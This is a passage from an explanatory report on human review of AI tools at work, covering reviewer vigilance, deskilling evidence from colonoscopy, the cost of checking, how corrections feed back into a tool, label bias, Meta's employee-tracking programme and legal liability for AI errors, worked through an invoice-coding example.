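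Airports continue this practice on the job. Their software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and then reports whether the screener found them. Planted errors measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, and they make errors common enough to keep the reviewer looking. Mackworth, who ran the wartime clock experiments, found that people stayed alert for longer when they learned immediately whether they had caught or missed a signal.

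In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the idea on searches for rare objects. Several attempts to make people miss fewer rare targets failed, but short bursts of practice with common targets and full feedback worked. Afterwards, people remained more willing to report a target even when targets were rare again.

They had become more willing to say "yes" rather than better at telling targets from other objects, which matters when most outputs are right. Suppose planted errors raise the invoice clerk's catch rate from 60% to 75% but also raise overcorrection from 1% to 1.5%. The clerk now misses 50 of the tool's 200 errors instead of 80, but spoils 147 correct codes instead of 98. Total errors for the month rise from 178 to 197, though a manager who counted only the planted errors would report an improvement.

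The test therefore has to include invoices that the company knows are correct, and the feedback has to cover needless changes as well as missed errors. The software must also replace every planted error with the right code before it posts the invoice. Errors from the tool's own history make better test material than invented ones, which a clerk may learn to recognise. Even then, the test covers only the kinds of error that somebody has already found.

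### Shorter turns and fewer items

Mackworth's volunteers avoided the usual decline when they alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest. Similarly, under EU aviation rules, airport staff who face a steady flow of X-ray images should normally review them for no more than 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least ten minutes away.

If the company's invoice clerk followed the same pattern, they would spend about 107 of their 160 working hours a month reviewing. At a minute per invoice, they could review 6,400 of the 10,000 invoices, so the company would need a second person for more than half of the month. The company would not lose all of the time between reviewing periods, because the clerks could do other work then.

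Twenty minutes may be the wrong limit for invoices, which take more active work to review than X-ray images. The company can find a better limit by comparing catch rates on planted errors early and late in a session. Shorter sessions will not always be enough. The testers in Anthropic's experiment with a coding agent got worse as a session went on, but they missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

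### Holding reviewers to account

Being answerable for errors can make people check more carefully, depending on what they have to answer for. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The students could check the aid against their instruments, but not every office reviewer has what they need to check an AI tool's work.

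Accountability can also make people rely less on AI because they care how that reliance looks. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers could revise their answers after seeing an AI's recommendation. Those who knew that a human resources evaluator would see how much they relied on the AI relied on it less. The reduction was equivalent to overruling a random 14% of the recommendations that the other workers accepted.

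An invoice clerk might respond in the same way if the manager treats a high approval rate as a sign of laziness. The clerk can lower the rate by changing some codes, without reading more carefully. With a tool that is right 98% of the time, most of those changes would be mistakes. It is safer to judge the clerk on a sample of finished invoices, counting both missed errors and needless changes, and to consider whether the clerk had the time and information to do better.

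### Designing the whole job

*Keeping an Eye on AI*, published in March 2026 by 20 researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, offers a framework for the whole arrangement. It defines effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely and less severe. The people doing it need five things:

- the relevant information, in time to use it;
- a realistic chance of noticing it;
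- the ability to interpret it correctly;
- the authority, skill and willingness to act;
- an action that is feasible in the circumstances.

These conditions help in choosing a remedy. The van hire fails the first condition because nothing on the invoice mentions the office move. A purchase order beside the invoice would help a clerk who had never heard of the move, but a forced pause or a stricter manager would not. If a clerk spots the error but a manager punishes delays to the payment run, the fourth condition fails, and a better screen won't help.

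The framework gives a role to people who enforce legal and contractual duties, as well as to the radiologists and safety officers in its hospital example. Its developers turned it into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down who decided what revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people find gaps in an oversight plan, but nobody measured whether an organisation that fills it in catches more errors.

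Faas and colleagues studied the job itself, following their eight statistics tutors through twelve weekly meetings, two workshops and four questionnaires. By the halfway point, the tutors found reviewing an AI assistant's conversations repetitive and were unsure what their feedback achieved. For about the last three weeks, the researchers gave them a new interface with these features:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
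- a way to save a conversation for later;
- comments on the tutors' own feedback;
- a page for sharing interesting cases with other tutors;
- a way to message the student.

The researchers also revised the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' earlier feedback, so that the tutors could see an effect.

The tutors most valued the filter and the shared page. Seven of the eight rated their sense of mastery higher after the changes, and the eighth gave the same rating as before. But seven rated the work no more sociable than before, or less so, despite praising the shared page. The researchers suggest that a little contact made the tutors notice how much was missing.

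Some of the trouble lay outside the interface, because the tutors had no agreed standard for how the assistant should behave. One noticed that they had criticised opposite faults in different conversations. Someone in charge has to set a standard before the interface can display it. An accounts department has the same problem if two clerks disagree about whether a conference dinner counts as travel or entertainment, because each will "correct" codes that the other approved.

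Faas and colleagues measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's errors they found. The new interface was also introduced near the end of term, and there was no comparison group. A more interesting job may well lead to better reviewing over the years, but this three-month study could not show whether it does.

### Do reviewers stay able?

All these remedies assume that the reviewer could do the task without the tool, which may become less true as the reviewer loses practice.

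The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI detector in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the detector was introduced with examinations done without it in the three months after.

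Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the introduction (28.4%) and 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%). The detection rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

The study used existing records and had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, so some other change during the winter may explain the fall in detection. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower detection, and included more men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers were surprised that the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates. That could partly be chance, since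 a centre that has an unusually good three months will tend to do worse in the next three.

The doctors may also have got used to waiting for the AI's marker and kept the habit on days when it was off, so a fall in detection does not show that they had lost a skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, argue that people who work with a reliable tool move their attention to other parts of the task. They think this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. They want hospitals to measure performance separately with and without AI and to schedule regular practice without it.

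In their published reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials. They also raised the possibility that trials comparing days with and without AI exaggerate how much it helps, because using AI may make doctors worse on the days without it.

One later trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, before they had an AI detector, while they used it, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study. The outcome was the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

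| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise from 31.9% to 39.5% was statistically significant. After the AI was removed, neither group differed reliably from its starting point, so the doctors showed no loss of skill and no clear learning from the tool. The evidence on learning is thin because three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also lasted long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could have hidden a small loss of skill.

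Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. An office where the tool normally works is closer to the Polish case. If the clerk there has stopped looking independently, that matters every day, because the clerk will miss whatever the tool misses.

Beginners who use AI may never acquire the skill. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested this in an experiment for Anthropic, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant, and then quizzed everyone without it. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI group finished slightly sooner, but the difference could have been due to chance. Participants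 who asked the AI about concepts tended to score better than those who had it do the work, but they chose how to use it, so the difference may have other causes. The quiz came straight after the task, so it did not measure skill after months of work.

Training with AI does not always produce weaker professionals. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) is a retrospective study of six doctors, in which those who had trained with AI detection later scored better on quality measures. With only six people, differences in ability could explain much of this result. AI that points at a polyp may also teach a beginner what to look for, whereas a beginner has less to practise when AI writes the whole program.

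The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that employers require staff to work regularly without the tool, as airlines require pilots to practise flying by hand. No experiment has established how much practice a reviewer needs. A company can at least check whether its clerks are getting worse by having them code the same kind of invoice sample without the tool every few months and comparing their codes with the experts'.

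### What checking costs

Suppose a task takes ten minutes by hand, and checking the AI's version takes four. If a person checks every output, the tool saves at most six minutes, or 60%, however good it is. Corrections reduce the saving further:

minutes saved per task = time by hand − time to check − (share needing repair × time to repair)

If a bad output has to be redone from scratch, each repair takes ten minutes, and the saving disappears when 60% of outputs need one. The remedies have a price too:

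| Arrangement | Average minutes per task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| One person checks everything, no repairs | 4.0 | 60% |
| The same, with 10% of outputs redone | 5.0 | 50% |
| The same, with 30% of outputs redone | 7.0 | 30% |
| Two people check everything, 10% redone | 9.0 | 10% |
| One person checks, 10% redone, and staff do one task in ten without the tool | 5.5 | 45% |
| The reviewer does the whole task before seeing the tool's answer | at least 10.0 | none |

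A realistic checking time is hard to choose, because a check may be quick only because it misses errors. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people spent nearly twice as long on tasks where they found the hidden defect as on those where they missed it. If a proper check took proportionally longer here, the four minutes would become about seven and a half, and the saving would fall from 60% to around 26%. The longer times in the experiment included repairs, so this estimate somewhat overstates the extra time a proper check takes.

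Savings can still be large in routine work. Uber cut the average time to handle an invoice by 70%, including the time for an employee to review it. But the company did not report how many errors those employees caught, so it is unclear whether they were checking properly.

People can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 real tasks, allowing AI on a random selection of them. The programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason for an employer to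 time the work instead of asking staff how much time they save.

Reviewers also have to be paid for that time. Tsipursky (2026), in *Every AI Rollout Needs an Employee Correction Window*, proposes that employers set aside a period, often 30 to 60 days, in which staff can flag doubtful outputs and have a named manager pause the tool. He wants staff to have paid hours for this and protection when they speak up. He offers no measurements, but his proposal addresses the common mistake of requiring staff to check outputs without removing any of their other work.

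As a tool improves, repairs take less time but checking takes just as long. In the ten-minute example, a tool that is wrong 2% of the time needs an average of 0.2 minutes of repairs and four minutes of checking per task. Any further large saving in time has to come from checking fewer outputs.

That would free time to check the remaining ones properly. Suppose coding an invoice by hand takes two and a half minutes, so a one-minute check saves the same 60%. If the clerk codes the 1,000 least certain invoices and a random 300 of the others without seeing the tool's answers, the work takes about 54 hours a month, plus time to settle disagreements. Checking all 10,000 would take 167 hours. The clerk also judges those 1,300 invoices independently and gets regular practice.

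## Do employees' corrections make the tool better?

Correcting an AI tool's error fixes one output. The correction improves the tool only if somebody collects it, works out what it means and uses it to change how the tool behaves. Many employers have never arranged this, and some contracts forbid the provider to train on a customer's data. Many organisations nevertheless expect the tool to learn from reviewers' corrections. The idea of a supervised period often depends on such learning, because the tool would then need fewer corrections.

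### One correction, step by step

Suppose the clerk changes the code for the van hire from travel to relocation. Replacing the tool's category with the one a person judges right is known as relabelling. For the new label to improve the tool, six things have to happen:

1. The software records the invoice, the tool's code, the clerk's code and the version of the tool.
2. Somebody works out why the clerk made the change.
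3. Someone with authority over the accounts decides whether the clerk was right.
4. The company or the provider turns the correction into a rule, a stored example or a training label.
5. They test the altered tool on old invoices whose right codes they already know.
6. They release it, and keep the previous version in case they have to go back.

When a clerk changes the code on a van hire invoice from "travel" to "relocation", the log shows only that change. The clerk could have meant that this supplier's bills are always relocation, that van hire always is, or that anything bought for the office move is. Only the last is true, and the invoice doesn't mention the move. If the provider trains the tool on this invoice, the tool may start coding every van hire as relocation and get the next sales trip wrong, even though the clerk's correction was right. Giving the tool the purchase order would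 have been a better fix.

The choice in the fourth step between a rule, stored examples and training labels also matters. A rule, such as "use relocation if the purchase order names the office move", is easy to read and to withdraw, but somebody has to be able to state it. With stored examples, the software looks up similar past corrections for each new invoice and shows them to the model. Corrections take effect at once, but a wrong one affects similar invoices just as quickly. Training labels change the model itself and can teach it patterns that nobody could put into words, but it is then hard to trace a bad answer to the label that caused it.

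Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, studied the complaints people make while chatting with an AI model. An AI model that sorted the complaints judged that only 47.9% should apply to everyone who asked the same question. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has made a useful correction, but others who ask for a pasta recipe may want meat.

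For the complaints that did apply to everyone, users' comments helped the models rewrite their answers. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the user's comment and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. These figures are approximate because the AI judge that counted the fixes agreed only weakly with a human checker on these real conversations. They also cover only the answer the user complained about, not the model's answers to later users.

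Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a difficulty with the fifth step too. They took the cases in which only the rewrite based on the comment had fixed the problem, and had an AI judge compare the two rewrites. The judge chose the fixed answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. A company that uses an AI model to decide whether a new version is better could therefore reject the version that fixed what its staff had complained about.

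### Lawyers who trained a classifier

Litigation was an early example of this process in office work. Each side in an American lawsuit usually has to hand over relevant documents, and a large company may hold millions of emails. From around 2010, some firms had lawyers read a small share of them and mark each as relevant or not. A classifier learned from those marks and scored the rest. The lawyers then read the documents it scored highly and corrected its errors, and it learned from the corrections.

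Lawyers generally regard Judge Andrew Peck's opinion in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a discrimination case with about three million emails, as the first by an American court to approve the use of software that lawyers train to find relevant documents. The proposed procedure had seven rounds of correction, with lawyers reading at least 500 documents in each. They would then read a random 2,399 of the documents the software had rejected, to see how many relevant ones it had missed. The defendant also agreed to show the other side the training documents and the lawyers' marks on them, except for legally privileged documents.

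Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack (2011), in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review*, compared two software-assisted teams with people who read every document. The software-assisted teams found about 77% of the relevant documents on average, and the readers found about 59%. One team's software learned from its reviewers' marks, while the other's used rules that specialists wrote. Cormack had worked on one of the teams, and he and Grossman had picked two of the strongest from a public evaluation, so the comparison shows what good systems could do rather than what a typical firm achieved.

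An accounts department lacks some of the conditions that helped the lawyers. A litigation classifier is used for one case, and a senior lawyer can settle what counts as relevant. The opposing side has a strong reason to look for wrongly marked documents, and the final sample includes documents that the software rejected. Nobody outside the accounts department is trying to prove the clerk wrong, and nobody rechecks the invoices the clerk approved unless someone arranges a sample.

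### Comments that become a new prompt

*CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a current system that makes most of the six steps visible. Researchers use it to sort text, such as conversations with companion chatbots, according to a codebook, a written guide to the categories. A language model sorts the text by following written instructions, called a prompt. Many older labelling tools let people correct the model's labels but leave the prompt unchanged, so the model can make the same mistake in the next batch.

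In CALICO, an expert describes a mistake in ordinary words. The system condenses the comment into guidance, such as where one category ends and another begins, and stores it with the project. It then drafts a change to the prompt and marks what is new. The change takes effect only after the expert approves it, and the system saves each approved prompt as a separate version.

If experts have also labelled some examples, the software can search for a better prompt automatically. It learns from 15% of the examples and uses another 42% to choose between candidate prompts, dropping any change that lowers the score by more than half a percentage point. It keeps the remaining 43% for a single final test, in which average accuracy on four categories rose from 58.5% to 71.5% against one expert's labels and from 56.1% to 63.5% against another's. These gains came from the labelled examples, and Yuan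 and colleagues did not measure whether the written comments improved anything or how well the system works for people doing their jobs.

They kept the two experts' labels apart because the experts often disagreed, giving the same answer only 34.8% of the time when judging how intimate a message was. A prompt tuned on the first expert's labels matched that expert on 75.2% of the test messages and the second expert on 41.0%. A prompt tuned on the second expert's labels matched the second on 71.4% and the first on 51.4%. There were only 35 test messages, but the gaps are large. If two clerks disagree about how to code conference dinners, the invoice tool's answer will likewise depend on whose corrections it learned from, unless somebody settles the question first.

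### Why a log of corrections misleads

Even with one clerk and one agreed standard, the corrections can be poor teaching material. In the invoice example, where the clerk catches 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly changes 1% of its correct codes, a month's 10,000 invoices divide like this:

| | Clerk left the code alone | Clerk changed the code |
|---|---|---|
| Tool was right | 9,702 | 98 |
| Tool was wrong | 80 | 120 |

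Of the 218 logged corrections, 98 (45%) are themselves wrong, and the log records the 80 missed errors as confirmed.

If the provider trains the tool only on the changes, nearly half of the labels are wrong. If it trains on all 10,000 final codes, 98.2% of the labels are right, which is barely better than the tool's own output, already right 98% of the time.

Employees are also likely to miss some kinds of error more than others. Suppose the month includes 100 credit notes, and the tool miscodes them all in the same way. Nobody has taught the clerk how to code credit notes, so the clerk corrects only 30. The final records contain 70 credit notes with the tool's wrong code and 30 with the right one. A model that learns from those records will tend to pick the more common code and keep making the mistake.

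Testing the new version against the same records makes this worse. The old tool agrees with the records on 70 of the 100 credit notes. A version that coded every credit note correctly would agree on only 30, so a manager would probably reject it. The manager could not detect the problem from the overall figures. The old tool disagrees with the final codes on 218 invoices, an apparent error rate of 2.18%, which is close to the true 2%. A perfect tool would disagree on 178, an apparent error rate of 1.78%.

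Blind labelling, in which an accountant codes a random sample of invoices without seeing the tool's codes or the clerk's, exposes the problem. In a sample of 1,000, the accountant should find about 20 errors by the tool, including eight that the clerk approved, and about ten correct codes that the clerk changed to wrong ones. About ten of the invoices would be credit notes, and the tool would code all of them wrongly. Coding the sample takes about 42 hours, at two and a half minutes per invoice. The company should keep the sample out of the training data, because a tool can do well on invoices it has learned from and still fail on new ones.

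Selective escalation also leaves gaps in the corrections, because employees can't correct errors in invoices that nobody reads. If the provider treats the lack of a correction as approval, those errors are labeled as correct in the tool's training data.

### When reviewed labels flatter the tool

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) measured how far reviewing a language model's suggestions can pull people's labels towards the model's. They recruited 410 people to label excerpts from community conversations. The main part of the experiment used 200 excerpts about health and vaccination in New York, with 20 possible labels, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Some groups worked without the tool, while others saw labels suggested by GPT-4, which they could accept or ignore.

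The groups that saw GPT-4's suggested labels chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them, while the groups that worked alone chose 40%. The unaided groups applied one label, for people who based their vaccine decision on data, to four excerpts, while a group that saw suggestions applied it to 19. A health department that counted the labels would have reached different conclusions about its residents depending on whether the groups had seen the suggestions.

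Schroeder and colleagues then treated each set of human labels as the right answers and scored GPT-4 against it. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model proposes wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4's output was the same both times, but it scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Llama, a model from Meta, Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

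The labels were matters of interpretation, so GPT-4 may sometimes have been right and the unaided majority wrong. People with training in the subject might also have resisted the suggestions better than these online workers did. Even so, the 0.79 isn't a reliable measure of accuracy, because the people who supplied the answers had seen the model's. People felt more confident with GPT-4's suggestions, but they weren't faster. They took 54 seconds per excerpt on average without the suggestions and 66 to 79 with them, though part of the increase came from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were.

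### What makes people correct more, or less

Employers may hope to get better corrections by asking for more detail, offering a bonus or choosing the right people. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested these ideas in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 online participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions, and had to decide whether the figure was right. The researchers presented the figures as extracted by an AI but had written them themselves. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

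Half of the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They rejected fewer figures than the others, so they missed more errors but also made fewer needless changes. They were slightly more accurate overall (68% versus 66%), but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

The extra work could still help in an office, where most outputs are right. Suppose it lowered the invoice clerk's catch rate from 60% to 55% and the overcorrection rate from 1% to 0.7%. The month would end with 159 errors instead of 178. The log would hold ten fewer genuine corrections, but the share of its changes that were wrong would fall from 45% to 38%. A company that mainly wants to find the tool's mistakes could split the task, as Beck and colleagues advise, so that one person flags doubtful outputs and another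 supplies the answers.

A 75-pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no consistent effect, perhaps because it was too small or because the task was too hard for extra effort to help. Participants corrected 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to see. Only 21% of participants accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with those rules. Training a tool on their answers would therefore help it much more with copying numbers than with applying the rules.

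Participants' attitudes made more difference. A week earlier, 1,230 of the 2,784 had answered a survey about AI. Those who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors and were more accurate overall, though they also tended to reject more correct figures. Scepticism helped in this experiment because more than half of the scored figures were wrong, but it could do more harm than good with a tool that is nearly always right. The finding is more useful as a warning to providers, whose staff are likely to think well of AI and may miss errors when they label their product's output.

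### When a majority makes it worse

A company that doubts one clerk's corrections can ask three clerks and go with the majority. This helps only if each of them is right more often than not. Suppose that each has the same chance, p, of being right, and that they decide independently. The chance that all three are right is p³. The chance that exactly two are right is 3p²(1 − p), because any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore less reliable than a single clerk when

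p³ + 3p²(1 − p) < p

Dividing by p and rearranging gives (2p − 1)(p − 1) > 0. Since p is less than 1, the second bracket is negative, so the first must be too, and p is below one half. If each clerk is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 64.8% of the time, and at 40% the majority is right 35.2% of the time. If each is right 31% of the time, like the people who had to apply the emissions rules, the majority would be right about 23% of the time.

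In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show the same thing with images of white blood cells. Students had to pick out blasts, which are cancerous cells. When only one image in ten showed a blast, the students missed 51.1% of the blasts, in line with the general tendency to miss rare targets. Taking a majority vote of seven students raised the share of missed blasts further. In most other conditions, where individual students were usually right, voting reduced errors.

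Epping and colleagues then tried to correct the bias on DiagnosUs, an app where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants saw a mix of unlabelled images and images with known answers, and received feedback on the second kind. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images. Among the images with feedback, they made up 20% for some participants and 50% for others. Some participants answered yes or no, while others gave the probability that the cell was a blast.

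Balanced feedback worked roughly as the researchers hoped. Participants who saw blasts in half of the feedback images missed fewer blasts in the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms, so the two kinds of error became more even. Missing a cancer cell is usually worse than taking a second look at a healthy one. With invoices, however, the extra false alarms could outweigh the extra errors caught, as with planted errors.

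The other remedy, recalibration, adjusts people's answers afterwards. It uses this formula:

ln(f/(1 − f)) = α ln(p/(1 − p)) + β

Here p is the probability people gave and f is the adjusted probability. The number α makes the answers more or less extreme, and β moves them all up or down. Epping and colleagues estimated α and β from the images with known answers.

Among participants whose feedback was 20% blasts, adjusting each person's answers separately backfired, and the average of nine people's adjusted answers missed more than half of the blasts. Adjusting that average again cut the share missed to about 9%, with false alarms at about 3%. Combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28%. The averages were informative but too low. Roughly three-quarters of the images averaging between about 29% and 43% were blasts, so a 50% cut-off discarded most of the useful evidence.

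The researchers also trained image classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new images. The classifiers mostly reproduced the pattern of errors in their labels, and with 20% feedback, those trained on the twice-adjusted labels missed the fewest blasts. But classifiers trained on the yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly fewer than the 28% that the labels themselves missed. Some of the researchers work for Centaur Labs, which runs DiagnosUs, but these results are easier to trust than most company research because the correct answers were known.

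An accounts department could copy the method by asking clerks how likely each code is to be wrong and using a blind sample to adjust their answers. The department would need many known errors to estimate α and β well, but a random sample of 1,000 invoices would contain only about 20. It would have to add errors it had already found, then adjust for errors being much rarer in ordinary work than in the sample.

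### Training data made at work

All of this takes people's time, and what they produce remains valuable to the company long after it has paid for it. An employer can also collect training data without asking anyone for corrections. *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta told its US employees it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, along with some images of their screens, to train AI agents to do office work.

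Meta argued that agents need examples of how people really use computers. It said its models struggled with simple tasks such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts, and employees could help just by doing their normal work. It also said that it would protect sensitive material and would not use the recordings to judge anyone's performance. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, imagined agents that "primarily do the work" while employees direct, review and improve them.

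When someone asked how to opt out, Bosworth replied that nobody could opt out on a company laptop. Meta did not run the programme in Europe because of privacy and labour laws there. In the same week, it confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

Meta's staff objected that the tracking software could capture passwords, immigration papers and card details, and some feared they were training their replacements. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reports that by early June the company was letting them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. Later that month an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the data included private conversations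 and performance data. Meta said it had no sign that any employee had looked at the data improperly.

Meta then suspended the programme but, as of mid-September 2026, had not cancelled it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). More than 1,800 employees had signed a petition to scrap it. Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if the programme returned, but it has not said whether it trained any models on the data it had already collected. The fear of replacement had some basis. In August, Meta reportedly dropped a plan to reorganise around AI that would have eliminated thousands of jobs, because the AI was not good enough (Shanklin, *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan*, 2026).

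Meta's argument is reasonable for teaching an agent to open a menu, which almost any employee does correctly, but it is weaker for work that needs judgment. A recording of the invoice clerk would include the 98 needless changes and the 80 missed errors, and nothing in it would mark them as mistakes.

Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Canada, objects to such programmes on other grounds. *AI and the hidden wage theft of automation training* starts from the old indignity of having to train one's own replacement before a layoff. Handing over a job used to be a separate task that everyone could see. With continuous recording, employees do it all day as they work. De Stefano calls this "stealth wage theft" because the employer pays for the work but not for the material it receives for automating that work later.

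An employer could answer that it pays for the employee's time and has always been free to learn from how people work. De Stefano accepts that employers have long done this, but thinks AI changes the scale, and that someone hired to do a job has not agreed to help automate it. "Theft" is still a strong word for recordings that take none of the employee's time, because it is hard to say how much pay is missing.

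The argument is more persuasive when correcting the tool is extra work. De Stefano cites an academic editor who was asked to correct the work of new "assistant editors", which turned out to be an AI system. The publisher cut her fee, though she said correcting the AI could take longer than editing from scratch.

The invoice clerk's case falls in between. Explaining 218 changes a month at a minute each takes less than four hours, which the company can easily pay for. But if those explanations help the company move from checking every invoice to the lighter arrangement described earlier, it saves about 113 hours of reviewing a month, and the clerk may lose most of their job.

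De Stefano thinks existing law gives employees little help. In Canada, employees can sometimes claim to have been dismissed if their employer imposes a substantial change to their job, but the employer can point out that the title, hours and salary are the same. In the United States, employees who refuse to take part risk being fired for insubordination. De Stefano therefore wants employers to negotiate with workers collectively before introducing such a system, to treat help with automation as paid work, and to stop reusing data from security or quality checks for training without strong safeguards.

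The bonus in Beck and colleagues' experiment achieved little, so paying for corrections may not make them more accurate, and the main reason to pay is fairness. Job security may matter more for quality. The tool can learn from the van hire only if the clerk explains about the office move, and a clerk who expects to lose the job by writing good explanations has little reason to write them.

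## Who is liable in law when the output is wrong?

People can lose money, a job or their health because of an error that nobody corrects in time. Most of the rules that decide who pays compensation are older than AI. In a negligence claim, for example, the injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the loss. An AI tool is not a legal person, so the claim has to be against the deployer, the provider or an individual.

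### Air Canada and its chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, people who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's actual policy, on a page linked in the reply, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt bought flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused to pay.

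In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal treated a chatbot's wrong answer as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it had been careless in making it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website.

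Rivers also rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right answer elsewhere on the site. The airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages, for a total of $812.02 including interest and fees.

Business Law Today points out that this was not a court decision, and courts elsewhere do not have to follow it. The ruling also leaves open whether a clear written disclaimer would have protected the airline. Air Canada said that its contract terms excluded liability but never produced them.

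No employee had approved the chatbot's answer, but Air Canada would probably have been liable even if one had, because employers generally answer for the wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. In England, Canada and the United States, the employer is liable even if it did nothing wrong itself. German law lets an employer escape some of these claims by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully, but not when the employee was carrying out the employer's contract with the injured person. A reviewer may reduce the errors that reach customers, but rarely changes whom those customers can sue.

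### Lawyers who sign and doctors who decide

Members of regulated professions face more legal risk because courts and licensing bodies can penalise them personally. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and it invented court decisions. A colleague signed the filing without reading the decisions it cited. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for help, but court rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of their filings. He also faulted the lawyers for standing by the citations after the other side questioned them.

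Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court cases in which someone relied on material that an AI had made up. The list had reached 1,545 cases by 4 June 2026, according to *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, and some ended without a penalty, so the total is not the number of lawyers punished.

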